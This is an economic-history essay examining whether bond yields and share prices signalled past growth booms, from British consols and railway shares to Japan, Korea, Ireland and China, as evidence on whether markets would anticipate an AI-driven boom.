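Some of the wartime yield on consols was compensation for risk. Clark compares consols with rent charges, fixed annual payments that landowners owed to the Crown. Landowners could buy out these payments for a lump sum, which was a perfectly safe investment. From 1794 to 1815, consols yielded on average 0.67 percentage points more than this investment, even after income tax. The gap had gone by the 1820s. The only obvious reason Clark can find for accepting the lower return is doubt that the government would keep paying interest on consols.

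The doubt explains perhaps a third of the rise in yields during the worst years of the war, and its effect was about twice as large as that of a fully foreseen Industrial Revolution. But investors also valued British debt for its safety compared with other countries' bonds, and *Exorbitant Privilege Gained and Lost* estimates that this lowered its annual yield by about one percentage point before the First World War.

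### A legal ceiling of 5%

British law also limited what private lenders could charge. Parliament cut the maximum from 6% to 5% in 1714. Temin and Voth found in *Interest Rate Restrictions in a Natural Experiment* that loans then became larger and people without good connections had more trouble borrowing. Adam Smith defended such a ceiling. He wrote that if the legal maximum were 8 or 10%, most of the money would go to "prodigals and projectors", because sober borrowers would not pay so much.

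The ceiling affected how the whole market responded to a shortage of savings, even though it did not apply to government debt. Temin and Voth (2005), in *Credit rationing and crowding out during the industrial revolution*, used the records of Hoare's, a private bank in London. In the early eighteenth century, the bank made 92% of its interest-bearing loans at the legal maximum. When money became scarce, it could not charge more, so it refused customers. In 1759, during the Seven Years' War, it told one customer that "instead of lending out money, we have called it in".

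Temin and Voth compared lending by Hoare's Bank with its long-run trend from 1720 to 1862. Lending was about 5% below trend in wartime and 4% above it in peacetime. When the government's debt was 10% above its own trend, the bank's lending was 2 to 3.4% lower than usual. This effect is substantial but well short of Williamson's pound-for-pound crowding out. Industrial output also fell below trend in wartime, but only in years when the bank lent less than usual.

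These results come from one bank, and Temin and Voth acknowledge that they cannot tell how typical it was. Clark also objects that if the ceiling had starved the economy of credit, investors would have demanded much higher returns on land and other assets the ceiling did not cover, and they did not. Temin and Voth answer that such returns did not come from financial markets. Given the evidence from Hoare's, wars probably did squeeze some private borrowers, but Clark's evidence makes it unlikely that the squeeze was as severe as Williamson thought.

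Either way, interest rates were a poor measure of how much people wanted to invest. Crafts estimates that the average rate of profit on capital rose from about 10% in 1770 to 15% in 1800 and 17% in 1860. He calculated these figures from national income, so nobody at the time could have looked them up. They suggest that the gains from industrialisation went to business owners, and that too little money moved from consols into industry to equalise returns. Naked Capitalism's *Debt Miracle* (2015) reverses Williamson's argument, crediting government debt with raising industrial profits and so speeding up industrialisation. But it also describes an economy in which industry earned high returns and attracted little capital.

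### What people expected

The most famous economists of the time did not expect growth to accelerate. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith described England's gradual improvement over the previous two centuries and saw no reason for it to stop soon. But he thought that profits and interest would fall as a country accumulated capital, and that a country could eventually become as rich as its soil, climate and position allowed. He also wrote that public debt would probably ruin the great nations of Europe in the long run. An investor who agreed would have had a reason to demand a higher yield on consols even without expecting faster growth.

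Thomas Malthus published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, when consol yields were near their peak. He was answering William Godwin and the Marquis de Condorcet, who believed in unlimited human progress. Malthus replied that population would grow whenever food became more plentiful, until most people were poor again. Past growth supported his view, since growth in output per head had reached 0.82% a year in the second half of the seventeenth century and then dropped to 0.19%. Crafts calculates that, if the economy had still worked as it had before industrialisation, the population growth of 1770 to 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they rose by 12%, though a gain of that size over fifty years would hardly have looked like a boom at the time.

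David Ricardo's views are especially interesting because he made his fortune trading government debt. In *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), he argued that a growing population would have to farm poorer land. Food would become more expensive, wages would have to rise to pay for it, and profits would fall until nobody had a reason to invest more. He thought better machinery and farming methods could repeatedly interrupt this decline but not end it.

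An investor who agreed with Smith or Ricardo would have expected interest rates to fall as the country grew richer. That was a reason to buy consols, and buying them would have lowered their yields. So even someone who foresaw several more decades of growth might have expected rates to fall, the opposite of what the Ramsey rule implies.

In 1815, Ricardo and Malthus both bet on the outcome of the war against Napoleon by investing in a loan that the government raised a few days before the Battle of Waterloo. Malthus lost his nerve and asked Ricardo to sell his share early, while Ricardo kept his own and made a large profit.

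### The view from 1800

In 1800, consols yielded between 4.5 and 5%, well over a point more than in 1792. The yield contained information about the war, the government's credit and the future of the currency. An observer could not have used it to tell whether growth was about to rise, because perfect foresight of growth by investors would plausibly have added at most about half a point, and each of the other influences could have raised or lowered the yield by as much. The observer also could not have compared bonds of different maturities to see when investors expected a change, because most government debt was perpetual and the law distorted the price of short private loans.

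The Industrial Revolution therefore hardly tests whether expected growth raises real rates, since few investors seem to have expected the growth. It is slightly better evidence about investors' foresight. Skilled traders with a lot of money at stake apparently missed the most important economic change in centuries, though it was so gradual that they lost little by missing it.

Consol yields could have ruled out only the expectation of a far larger acceleration. If investors in 1800 had been certain that growth would jump to 30% a year in 1815, consols would have yielded about 7% even in peacetime. If they had thought this 20% likely, the yield would have been 3.4%, almost the same as for the slow acceleration that actually happened.

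## Railway shares in the 1840s and American shares in the 1920s

By the 1840s, British investors could buy shares in the companies building the railways, and the prices of these shares moved far more than consol yields did. In theory, faster growth can lower share prices as well as raise them, so shares are not necessarily a better place than bonds to look for early signs of it, even though a share entitles its owner to part of a company's future profits.

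### Why faster growth can lower share prices

The dividend-discount formula gives the price of a share whose dividends grow at a steady rate:

P = D / (r + π − g)

D is next year's dividend, r the real interest rate, π the extra return that investors want for the risk of holding shares, and g the growth rate of dividends. Suppose a company will pay a dividend of $5 a share next year, its dividends grow by 2% a year, the real rate is 3% and the extra return is 4%. The share is then worth $5/0.05, or $100. If investors learn that dividends will grow by 4% a year and nothing else changes, the share is worth $5/0.03, or $167.

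If the whole economy speeds up, however, the real rate rises too. Assume that dividends grow as fast as consumption. Putting the Ramsey rule into the formula gives:

P = D / (ρ + π + g × (1/σ − 1))

Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also makes people less willing to wait for them. The table shows the price of the same share, with ρ at 1%.

| σ | Price at 2% growth | Price at 4% growth | Change |
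|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $71 | $56 | −22% |
| 1 | $100 | $100 | 0 |
| 2 | $125 | $167 | +33% |

When σ is 1, the two effects cancel exactly. Even a certain jump to 30% growth would leave the share at $100, although it would raise long-term bond yields enormously. When σ is below 1, the higher discount rate wins and the price falls. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually put σ below 1 and finance economists usually put it above. They also cite an estimate of 0.1, at which good news about growth would push share prices down sharply. (One sentence in their paper gives the condition the wrong way round, but this example is right.)

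A boom in a single industry, by contrast, hardly affects the national interest rate, so the price can rise to $167 whatever σ is. Railway shares could rise sharply because investors expected railways to earn more, even if they didn't expect unusual growth in the whole economy.

### Britain's railway boom

The first modern passenger railway opened between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830, and by 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of line. Many people thought the network was nearly complete. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, quotes a September 1843 issue of *The Economist* reporting that most of England's great lines already existed. Then good harvests and lower fares filled the trains, and dividends rose. Interest rates were also low. In April 1844 consols reached their face value, which meant a yield of 3%.

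*Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'* (Campbell 2010) uses weekly share prices for railways that were already running in 1843. Their shares rose by 72% between January 1843 and August 8, 1845, while shares in a sample of twenty large companies in other industries rose by 15%. By the end of 1850, the railway shares were 27% below their January 1843 level. A broader index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner 2012) peaked on the same day in August 1845 and had fallen by 66% by April 1850.

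Railway share prices peaked before most of the building began. Parliament had to approve each new line because companies needed legal power to make landowners sell, and construction then took several years. The table combines Odlyzko's figures with those in *Report to the Lords of the Committee of Privy Council for Trade* (1859) by Galton, a Board of Trade official.

| Year | Miles authorised | Railway investment | Share of GDP |
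|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% |
| 1849 | 16 | £24.8 million | 4.2% |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% |

In 1846 alone, Parliament authorised railway companies to raise £132.6 million, equal to 23% of that year's GDP. Many of the plans were never carried out. According to Galton, less than half the mileage authorised in 1846 was open at the end of 1858.

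On Campbell's figures, someone who bought shares in the established railways in January 1843 and held them until the end of 1850 earned about 6% in total, including dividends, compared with about 51% on the other companies. Someone who bought at the peak lost 44%. Most of the money came from people with some experience of business. Campbell and Turner found that merchants pledged 31% of the capital for new lines, while women and clergymen, who were stereotyped as naive investors, pledged 1.2%.

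These investors did foresee some short-term growth in dividends. Dividends peaked in July 1847, almost two years after share prices. Campbell found that when a railway's shares were expensive relative to its current dividend, the dividend tended to grow faster over the next two years but more slowly in the fourth and fifth. He also compared railways with other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railways look overpriced in 68 of those weeks if future dividends are ignored, in 4 if the next two years of dividend growth are included, and in 88 if the next seven years are included. The test uses the dividends that companies later paid as a stand-in for what investors expected, and some companies had inflated theirs. But leaving out the railways of George Hudson, the most notorious offender, barely changes the result.

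Investors had not foreseen how much the railways would compete with one another. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) calculates that established companies had a complete monopoly on 72% of their routes in 1843 but only 32% in 1850. Over the 1840s, passenger numbers grew by 180%, but passenger receipts grew by only 109%. By 1870, dividends had still not come near their old peak.

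The new lines were also poor investments in themselves. In *The Railway Mania*, Odlyzko (2012) reports that promoters promised lines that would cost about £20,000 a mile and bring in £2,000 a mile each year. The lines typically cost 50 to 100% more and brought in £1,000 to £1,500. Running costs took about half of that revenue, which left a yearly profit of roughly 2% on the money spent. Odlyzko argues that by mid-1846 investors had enough information to know that the railways as a whole could not earn an adequate return, but share prices took three more years to reach the bottom.

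Uncertainty can make share prices rise and then fall even when investors aren't foolish. The $100 share in the earlier example had dividends that were certain to grow by 2% a year. If they will instead grow by either 0% or 4% a year, with equal probability, the share is worth $71 in the bad case and $167 in the good one, or $119 on average. If investors then learn that the bad case is true, the price drops by 40%.

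Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi developed this idea in several papers. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) added a reason for share prices to fall even when a technology succeeds. While few firms use the technology, its failure would hurt few people. Once the whole economy is likely to depend on it, investors can no longer avoid the risk by holding other shares, so they want a higher return and pay less. The paper found support for this in the share prices of early American railroads and internet companies. But *The Greatest Bubble in History* (Campbell and Turner, 2010) found little evidence of the same effect in the British boom.

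The railway boom probably did not foreshadow faster economic growth. Odlyzko dates a long period of rapid development from about 1850, just after railway shares hit bottom. But his GDP figures are in current prices, which fell in the 1840s and rose in the 1850s, so the figures overstate any acceleration. Crafts and Mills, who adjusted for prices, fitted a single trend to output per head after 1822. Government bond yields also gave no sign that investors expected a national boom.

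Low interest rates probably helped raise share prices, so it would have been a mistake to read the high prices simply as a forecast of growth. An 1845 investment guide quoted by Campbell told readers to value a railway share by dividing its dividend by an interest rate of 4%, which made a £6 dividend worth £150. At 3%, the same dividend would be worth £200.

Falling prices were no more reliable as a signal. British railway shares had also boomed and collapsed in the 1830s, but the lines from that boom later earned good returns, as Odlyzko (2010) shows in *This time is different*. That experience may be one reason so many investors held on after 1845.

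### America in the 1920s

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but electricity took decades to change how factories worked. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to the need to redesign factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts, whereas small electric motors let owners arrange the machines to follow the order of the work. Electric motors supplied about half of the mechanical power in American manufacturing just after the First World War and about four-fifths by 1929. The proportion of homes with electricity rose from about a third to two-thirds during the 1920s.

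American productivity rose quickly in the 1920s. John Kendrick estimated that manufacturers' output per unit of labour and capital grew by about 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after hardly growing at all in the previous decade. For the private economy outside farming, Alexander Field put the growth rate at about 2% a year, roughly twice that of the previous two decades.

Share prices did not signal the productivity boom of the 1920s in advance. In August 1921, when the boom was already beginning, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, stood at 64. In Robert Shiller's data, American shares then cost only about five times their average real earnings over the previous ten years. By September 1929 the index had reached 381 and the multiple was about 33. By July 1932 the index had fallen 89%, to 41.

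Long-term US government bond yields fell from about 4.3% in 1922 to 3.6% in 1929, whereas the Ramsey rule predicts that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. Consumer prices were almost the same in both years, so the real yield probably fell too. However, the government repaid nearly a third of its debt during the decade, which made its bonds scarcer and may have lowered their yields. Lenders in 1922 may also still have feared a return of wartime inflation, which would have raised yields that year. It is also unclear how many investors expected the faster growth to last.

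Investors seem to have recognised valuable inventions. *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (Nicholas 2008) compared companies' patents with their share prices from 1910 to 1939. Investors valued patents much more highly in the 1920s than in the 1910s, and they responded to the quality of the inventions. The crash did not greatly change the value of this knowledge relative to buildings and machines. An earlier study, *Why Schumpeter was Right* (Nicholas 2004), found that 21% of the patents a sample of industrial firms had obtained between 1920 and 1928 were still cited by patents granted between 1976 and 2002.

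This doesn't settle whether share prices in 1929 were reasonable. Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott argued in 2004 that they were, once the value of patents and know-how was included. But *The New York Stock Market in the 1920s and 1930s* found that shares moved together more than the companies' shared prospects could explain, as they would if uninformed buyers were following a fad. *The Great Crash of 1929* (2019) credits new technology with much of the decade's growth but leaves open whether there was a bubble, since economists have no rigorous definition of one.

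Even if Nicholas is right about patents, American share prices rose only after productivity had accelerated. The crash was equally misleading about technology, since by Field's estimate productivity grew even faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s, despite the Depression. Shareholders gained little from this growth. Nicholas found that high-technology companies did not earn significantly higher returns than others for most of the 1930s.

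### Who receives the gains

A share index covers only listed companies, and a new technology may enrich others at their expense. Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic used this idea in 1999 to explain why American shares lost more than half their value relative to GDP between 1972 and 1974 and stayed low for a decade. They proposed that investors had realised how important computers would become and that established companies would be slow to adopt them. In their account, the total value of listed shares fell because many future winners were not yet listed or did not yet exist.

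Bart Hobijn and Jovanovic tested this in 2001. They found that the industries that later invested most in computers had lost the most value in 1973 and 1974. If the rise in oil prices were to blame, heavy users of energy should have suffered unusually large losses, but they had not. High inflation is another possible cause of the slump, and it is hard to believe that investors foresaw the computer age so clearly. But if Greenwood and Jovanovic are right, the fall in share prices was the early sign of technological progress.

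During a boom, share prices can instead overstate the gains from innovation. Haddad, Ho and Loualiche (2022), in *Bubbles and the Value of Innovation*, studied over a million patents and found that in bubbles an innovation raised its creator's share price by 40% more than later results justified. Competitors' share prices barely moved, although their profits suffered. An index of the whole market would therefore overstate innovators' expected gains and largely omit their competitors' losses.

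Chow and colleagues see similar problems in using share prices to forecast AI. Transformative AI might come from a company whose shares the public cannot buy, as was true of OpenAI when they wrote. The company's owners might have promised to give away profits above some limit, or a government might take it over.

Shareholders have not reliably earned higher returns in fast-growing countries either. In *Economic Growth and Equity Returns* (2005), Jay Ritter compared 16 countries from 1900 to 2002 and found a correlation of −0.37 between growth in income per person and real returns on shares. Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton also found a negative correlation in their long-run data. With so few countries, and two world wars in the period, this is weak evidence that growth harms shareholders, but it does not support the idea that they benefit from it.

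One reason is that growth often requires new capital. When companies issue shares to raise it, existing owners receive a smaller part of total profits. The capital invested in British railways roughly tripled between 1844 and 1850, while their revenue grew only about two and a half times. Competition can also pass the benefits of a technology to customers through lower prices and to workers through higher wages.

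Another possible reason is that investors saw the growth coming and paid for it in advance. Share prices would then have risen before the growth began, and people who bought afterwards would have earned ordinary returns or worse. Low returns in fast-growing countries are therefore compatible with investors having foreseen the growth. Testing for foresight requires looking at when prices rose, as Campbell did for the railways.

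## Capital controls in Japan and South Korea, open borders in Ireland

Japan, South Korea and Ireland each had years when output grew by about 10%, the pace above which Halperin expected American interest rates to rise a lot. If any past boom raised a country's bond yields, one of these should have. Yet nobody could have recognised these booms from official interest rates, because officials in Japan and Korea set the most important rates themselves, while Ireland's borders were open to capital and its rates followed Europe's.

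### Two economies growing at 10% a year

Japan's income per head had passed its pre-war level by 1956, according to the Canon Institute for Global Studies (2015), so its growth after that was more than a recovery. By 1973, income per head had reached 69% of the American level. Real growth was between 6.8% and 14.2% a year from 1968 to 1973, according to Japan's Ministry of Finance, and output per person rose about 8.2% a year.

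Collins and Park (1989) report in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy* that South Korea's economy grew by an average of 11% a year from 1966 to 1969. The national accounts in their *Data Appendix* (1989) imply growth of 8.1% a year from 1970 to 1986. Consumption per person grew more slowly, by about 4.7% a year, because the population was rising and investment took a growing share of output.

If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, the Ramsey rule would put the real interest rate at about 9% in Japan, using output per person as a stand-in for consumption, and at almost 6% in Korea. If σ is 0.5, the rates would be about 17% and 10%.

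These booms were also easier to foresee than Britain's. In 1960 the Japanese government adopted a plan to double national income within ten years, which required growth of about 7% a year. Korea began its first five-year plan in 1962. Nobody knows how many savers believed the plans, but Japanese firms behaved as if they expected growth to continue, increasing their capital investment by 27% in 1968.

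### How the controls worked

Financial repression usually starts with a ceiling on what banks may pay savers. Japanese banks paid about 4% on three-month deposits throughout the boom. Savers would normally have looked for higher returns elsewhere, but the government allowed only companies in basic industries to issue bonds, restricted the stock market and controlled movements of money across the border. Households left their savings in the banks. Yülek, in *On the Financial Repression in Japan During the High Growth Period (1953-73)*, doubts that a lack of alternatives fully explains this, because Turkey had similar rules but much smaller deposits relative to its economy.

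Low deposit rates let the banks lend at low rates. At those rates, firms wanted to borrow more than the banks had, so credit had to be rationed. The large city banks lent more than they took in and borrowed the difference from the Bank of Japan at below-market rates. In return, the Bank of Japan expected them to favour the industries that the ministries had selected.

Bond yields were not set freely either. Issuers sold new bonds at artificially high prices, and so at low yields, so a bank that resold them on the market made a loss. Banks bought government bonds anyway because they expected the Bank of Japan to buy them at a premium after a year. Their yields therefore contained almost no information about expected growth.

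Korea's government went further. President Park Chung Hee took power in 1961 and soon nationalised the banks, according to Country Studies' *Money and Banking*. Kim and Cho report in *Credit policies and the industrialization of Korea* that the state then set rates on both deposits and loans, and directed more than half of all bank credit. At the end of 1965, exporters could borrow at 6.5% while other firms paid 24%. Companies also needed the finance ministry's approval to borrow abroad.

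The banks lent almost nothing to consumers. This removed one of the theory's main links between growth and interest rates, because a Korean family that expected to be much richer in ten years could not borrow from a bank against that income.

Officials could also change real rates abruptly. In September 1965, on the advice of American economists, they doubled the rate on time deposits from 15% to 30%. Inflation was also falling, so the real return on a one-year deposit rose from about −15% in 1964 to 17% in 1966. Banks were now paying depositors more than they charged many borrowers, and according to K-Developedia's *Korea's Financial Control and Foreign Capital Mobilization in 1950s–70s*, the central bank had to subsidise them. Someone who watched only the real deposit rate would have seen it rise by 32 percentage points at the start of a boom and might have wrongly concluded that savers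 had foreseen the growth.

### Were Japanese rates really low?

Ronald McKinnon, who helped develop the idea of financial repression, did not consider Japan an example. He and Akiyoshi Horiuchi pointed out that Japanese borrowers paid higher rates than American or British ones until the late 1960s. Yülek replies that this comparison is weak evidence because capital controls cut Japan off from foreign lenders. In a closed economy with high demand for capital, rates could be higher than in New York and still be well below the domestic market-clearing rate.

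The dispute also depends on the choice of price index. Between 1953 and 1973, Japanese wholesale prices rose by 1.3% a year and consumer prices by 4.4%. A 4% deposit therefore earned 2.7% after wholesale inflation but lost 0.4% after consumer inflation. According to Japan's Ministry of Finance, the gap arose partly because wages rose even in small firms and on farms, where productivity was still low, which raised the prices of their products. McKinnon used wholesale prices, but consumer prices are the better choice here because the Ramsey rule is about people who postpone consumption. On that measure, bank loans cost about 3% in real terms, a third of what the rule predicts with σ at 1.

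Yülek's best evidence comes from interest rates that the government did not control. Banks usually charged one another more for overnight loans in the call market than they charged their own customers. Telephone bonds, which traded freely from 1961, also yielded more than bank loans. The comparison is rough because these are different kinds of loan, but a bank would not normally lend to a manufacturer at a lower rate than it paid to borrow overnight.

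Banks also effectively charged more than the official rate by requiring borrowers to keep part of each loan on deposit. Suppose a firm borrowed ¥100 million at 7.5% and had to keep ¥25 million in an account that paid 4%. It paid ¥6.5 million in net interest for the use of ¥75 million, an effective rate of 8.7%. If it had to keep ¥40 million on deposit, the effective rate was 9.8%. Banks would have had little reason to do this if they had been free to raise their rates.

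### Korea's curb market

Koreans who could not borrow from a bank went to the curb market, a network of private moneylenders outside the regulated system. The table compares curb market rates with other interest rates in the same years, after subtracting consumer price inflation. The data come from the *Data Appendix* and *An Overview of Korea's External Debt* (Collins and Park, 1989). The cost of a foreign loan includes the fall in the won, which made dollar debts more expensive to repay.

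| Period | Bank deposit | Bank loan | Foreign loan | Curb loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 14.3% | 11.8% | −2.3% | 41.8% |
| 1971–75 | 0.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% | 24.5% |
| 1976–80 | 0.4% | 0.7% | −3.2% | 24.0% |
| 1981–85 | 4.1% | 4.9% | 11.7% | 20.7% |

South Korea had no single interest rate in the late 1960s. A company with permission to borrow in dollars faced a negative real rate, while another paid a real rate of over 40% on the informal "curb" market. Many curb-market borrowers were small firms, speculators and people who needed cash urgently, according to Country Studies' *Financing Development*, but large companies used the market too. In 1972, the government made lenders and borrowers declare their informal loans, which totaled almost 80% of the money supply.

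It collected those figures to rescue the borrowers. Many firms had debts of three or four times their equity and were paying curb lenders about 3.5% a month. On August 3, 1972, a presidential decree cut the rate on informal loans to businesses to 1.35% a month and deferred repayment of principal for three years, after which borrowers had five years to repay it. Even if borrowers paid all the interest, a loan on these terms was worth less than half its face value when discounted at the old market rate. The curb market almost disappeared for nearly a year, then returned after oil prices rose in late 1973.

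Lenders could lose half their money by decree and often had poor collateral, so they would have charged high rates in a stagnant economy too. Nobody recorded their actual losses, but if they expected to lose, say, 15% of what they lent each year, a loan at 42% would return only about 21%, or 9% after the inflation of 1972. The controls also raised curb rates directly by reserving cheap bank credit for favoured firms and leaving everyone else to compete for what remained. A free-market rate would have been somewhere between the official rate and the curb rate, which were more than 20 points apart in the 1970s.

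The curb rate was not much use as an early warning either. It was already above 50% in 1963, when Korea was very poor and had little capital, and it fell over the next two decades while the economy kept growing quickly. The high rates are good evidence that capital was worth far more than banks charged for it, but they don't show how much growth Koreans expected.

### Why Ireland's boom did not raise Irish yields

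Before its boom, Ireland freed interest rates between 1985 and 1991 and removed exchange controls between 1988 and 1993, according to Tax Justice Network's *The Celtic Tiger, the Irish banking inquiry and a tale of two* (2015). The Carnegie Endowment (2010) reports that growth then averaged 9.6% a year from 1995 to 2000. Irish households gained less than this figure suggests, because American multinationals produced much of the growth and part of it went to their foreign owners as profit.

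Ten-year Irish government bonds yielded about 8.3% in 1995 and 5.5% in 2000, while inflation rose from about 2.5% to a little over 5%. If investors in each year expected inflation to stay at its current rate, the real yield fell from almost 6% to nearly zero. If in 2000 they expected inflation to drop back to 2%, the real yield still fell to 3.5%. Part of the decline came from Ireland's adoption of the euro in 1999, since investors no longer wanted extra yield for the risk of holding a small currency. European Sources Online notes that Irish long-term rates had been converging on Europe's before then, even though Irish officials were reluctant to cut short-term rates.

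If a German bond pays 5% and an equally safe Irish bond in the same currency pays 8%, investors who can move money freely will sell German bonds and buy Irish ones until the yields match. Ireland's bond market was tiny compared with Germany's, so almost all of the adjustment was in Irish yields. Economists call Ireland a small open economy, one open to foreign capital but too small to affect the world interest rate.

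The Ramsey rule still describes how households want their consumption to grow, but in a small open economy the amount they borrow adjusts instead of the interest rate. Suppose people expect income to grow by 7% a year for ten years and by 2% afterwards, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1. In a closed economy the ten-year real yield would be 8%. In a small open economy that can borrow at 3%, households would want to raise their consumption at once to about 60% above their income, borrow the difference from foreigners, and then increase consumption by only 2% a year. No country borrows on that scale, partly because lenders doubt they would get the money back. But an expected boom in such a country would still show up in foreign debt, investment and house prices rather than in bond yields.

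Sharing a currency even pushed the Irish real rate the wrong way. With the same nominal yield in both places, the two real rates differ only because of inflation:

Irish real rate = euro-area real rate − (Irish inflation − euro-area inflation)

*Divergent inflation rates in EMU* (Honohan and Lane, 2003) found that Irish inflation had been among the highest in the currency union since the euro's launch. In 2000 it was about three points above the average, so the real rate for an Irish borrower was about three points lower than for a typical European one. Traistaru-Siedschlag (2007) points out that low real rates strengthen booms by encouraging spending, which raises prices further. Over a longer period, high prices make a country less competitive and inflation has to fall, so the effect on real rates is smaller for long bonds than for short ones.

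People noticed the mismatch at the time. Kochan, in *Ireland*, described the euro-area rate of 3% as "wholly inappropriate" for an economy growing at almost 10%. *The Irish Times* estimated in *Irish economy heading for a hard landing* that rates would have been 7% or more if Ireland had kept a floating currency. That is a guess about what a central bank would have done to restrain inflation, so it doesn't measure the return investors wanted for waiting.

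Irish interest rates were below Germany's by 2005, after a decade of much faster growth. They rose far above Germany's only after the boom had ended. Donovan, in *Ireland and the Euro*, describes how a property bubble and a surge in public spending ended in the crisis of 2008 and an international bailout. By mid-2011, ten-year Irish yields were above 12% because investors feared the government would default.

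### Where an AI boom would be visible

Capital controls alone would make a country's yields a better guide to its own growth, because foreigners could not lend enough to hold yields down. But in Japan and South Korea, interest-rate ceilings made yields uninformative, and capital controls stopped savers from avoiding the ceilings by moving money abroad. China later combined similar controls with a large surplus of saving.

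With open borders, a country's real interest rate depends on world growth. If everyone faces the same real rate, a boom in one country raises that rate roughly in proportion to the country's share of world consumption. Ireland produced about 0.3% of world output in 2000. With σ at 1, an extra five percentage points of Irish growth would have raised the world rate by 0.01 to 0.02 points. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the same acceleration there would add about 1.25 points. If AI raised American growth alone from 2% to 30%, the world rate would rise by about seven points at first, and by more as the American share grew.

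British or Canadian inflation-linked bonds could therefore react to an American AI boom even if investors expected none at home. A small country that captured most of the gains from AI might see hardly any change in its own yields. Chow and colleagues used evidence from large, open bond markets without interest-rate ceilings, so the Asian and Irish booms do not refute their argument, but the fastest growth accelerations do not provide a clean test of it either.

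Governments might try to hold down yields in a future boom. A state with debt equal to its annual output would eventually pay another 3% of output a year if its borrowing costs rose by three percentage points. If investors foresaw the boom, interest payments would start to rise before the extra tax revenue arrived. Korea's government freed most lending rates in December 1988, then revoked the reform because rates rose (Park 1996, *Financial Liberalization*).

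Rich countries have held yields down too. The US Federal Reserve kept long-term government bond yields at or below 2.5% from 1942 to 1951, although inflation exceeded 14% in 1947. A central bank does this by offering to buy bonds at a fixed price. In the earlier example, the bond that pays $100 in thirty years is worth $40.66 if nobody expects a boom and $32.65 if investors see a 20% chance of one. If the central bank kept paying $40.66, those investors would sell it their bonds and the yield would stay at 3%. The size of its purchases would be a clue that something had changed, but investors who saw a 5% chance of a boom would be as eager to sell as those who saw a 50% chance. A government that buys back its own long bonds, as the US Treasury did in 2026, can also push yields down, though the distortion is less severe without a fixed price.

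A ceiling on ordinary bond yields could also distort the yields on inflation-linked bonds. The central bank would buy bonds with new money, and investors who feared inflation would buy inflation-linked bonds for protection. This would push real yields down just as the expected boom was pushing them up, so low yields would not show that investors had ruled out a boom. Bond yields in another large country that had not intervened in its market would be a better guide, provided that money could still cross the border. Rates on private loans would also help, although, as in the Korean curb market, much of such a rate can reflect the risk of default.

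## China after 1990 and the global surplus of saving

China's economy grew about as fast as Japan's had during its boom, but for longer, and by the 2000s it was large enough to affect interest rates elsewhere. Long-term real rates in rich countries fell during the years when China grew fastest. People in China had good reason to expect to be richer, yet they saved a larger share of their income as it grew, whereas the argument about AI assumes that people who expect to be richer will save less.

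### Fast growth and falling yields

Output per head in China grew by about 9% a year from 1992 to 2004 (Song, Storesletten and Zilibotti 2011, *Growing Like China*). Growth in total output peaked at over 14% in 2007. By then rapid growth can hardly have surprised anyone, because the Communist Party had set a goal in 2002 of quadrupling output between 2000 and 2020, which required growth of about 7% a year.

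If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 9% implies a real interest rate of about 10%. But Chinese households kept most of their savings in bank deposits, on which the government capped interest, and earned almost nothing after inflation. Yet China's saving rate, which includes saving by firms and the government, rose from 32.6% of output in 1980 to 42.3% in 2003 and 51.6% in 2008, according to *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates* (Obstfeld, 2023). The rise after 2003 implies that consumption grew about 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly than output.

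China invested heavily too, but it saved even more and lent the difference abroad. This difference, its current account surplus, grew from $7 billion in 1996 to $56 billion in 2004, and reached about 10% of the country's output in 2007. Much of the lending went through the central bank, which bought foreign currency to hold down the value of the yuan. Its foreign reserves rose from $21 billion in 1992 to $2.1 trillion in June 2009.

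Meanwhile, Obstfeld's average of long-term real rates in twelve rich countries fell from 4.5% in 1992 to 3.7% in 2000, 2.3% in 2007 and zero in 2018. Yields on ten-year US inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) also fell, from 4.3% in March 2000 to about 1.8% in April 2005, although early TIPS yields tended to overstate real rates.

### Why saving rose with income

China's most productive firms could not easily borrow. State-owned banks preferred to lend to state-owned firms, which financed over 30% of their investment with bank loans, compared with less than 10% for private firms. Yet private firms' annual return on fixed assets was about nine percentage points higher. Their owners had to save to expand, and the higher returns gave them a strong incentive to do so.

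In Song and colleagues' model of what happened next, private firms grew and hired workers away from state firms. Among industrial workers at the two kinds of firm, the share in private firms rose from 4% in 1998 to 56% in 2007. The shrinking state firms needed fewer loans, while workers kept depositing their savings. Banks ended up with more deposits than they could lend at home and put the excess into foreign bonds. The return on capital stayed above 20% because private firms could keep recruiting from less productive ones without raising wages much. China was therefore lending to countries where investment was much less profitable than at home.

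The regional evidence for this account is mixed. In provinces where the private share of employment grew by ten percentage points more, the excess of saving over investment was about 10% of output larger. But when Song and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between provinces, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

People in the model make the same kind of saving decision as the household in the Ramsey example, but workers and business owners earn different returns. Song and colleagues set σ at 2 and the real deposit rate at 1.75%. At that rate, workers choose to increase their consumption by about 3% a year over their lives. The economy can still grow by about 11% a year because the workforce is expanding and each new generation starts on higher wages. Workers also have to pay for twenty years of retirement, so they save from the beginning. A business owner who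 earns 18% on capital prefers to live frugally at first and increase consumption by more than 30% a year. The boom therefore doesn't make either group eager to borrow for consumption.

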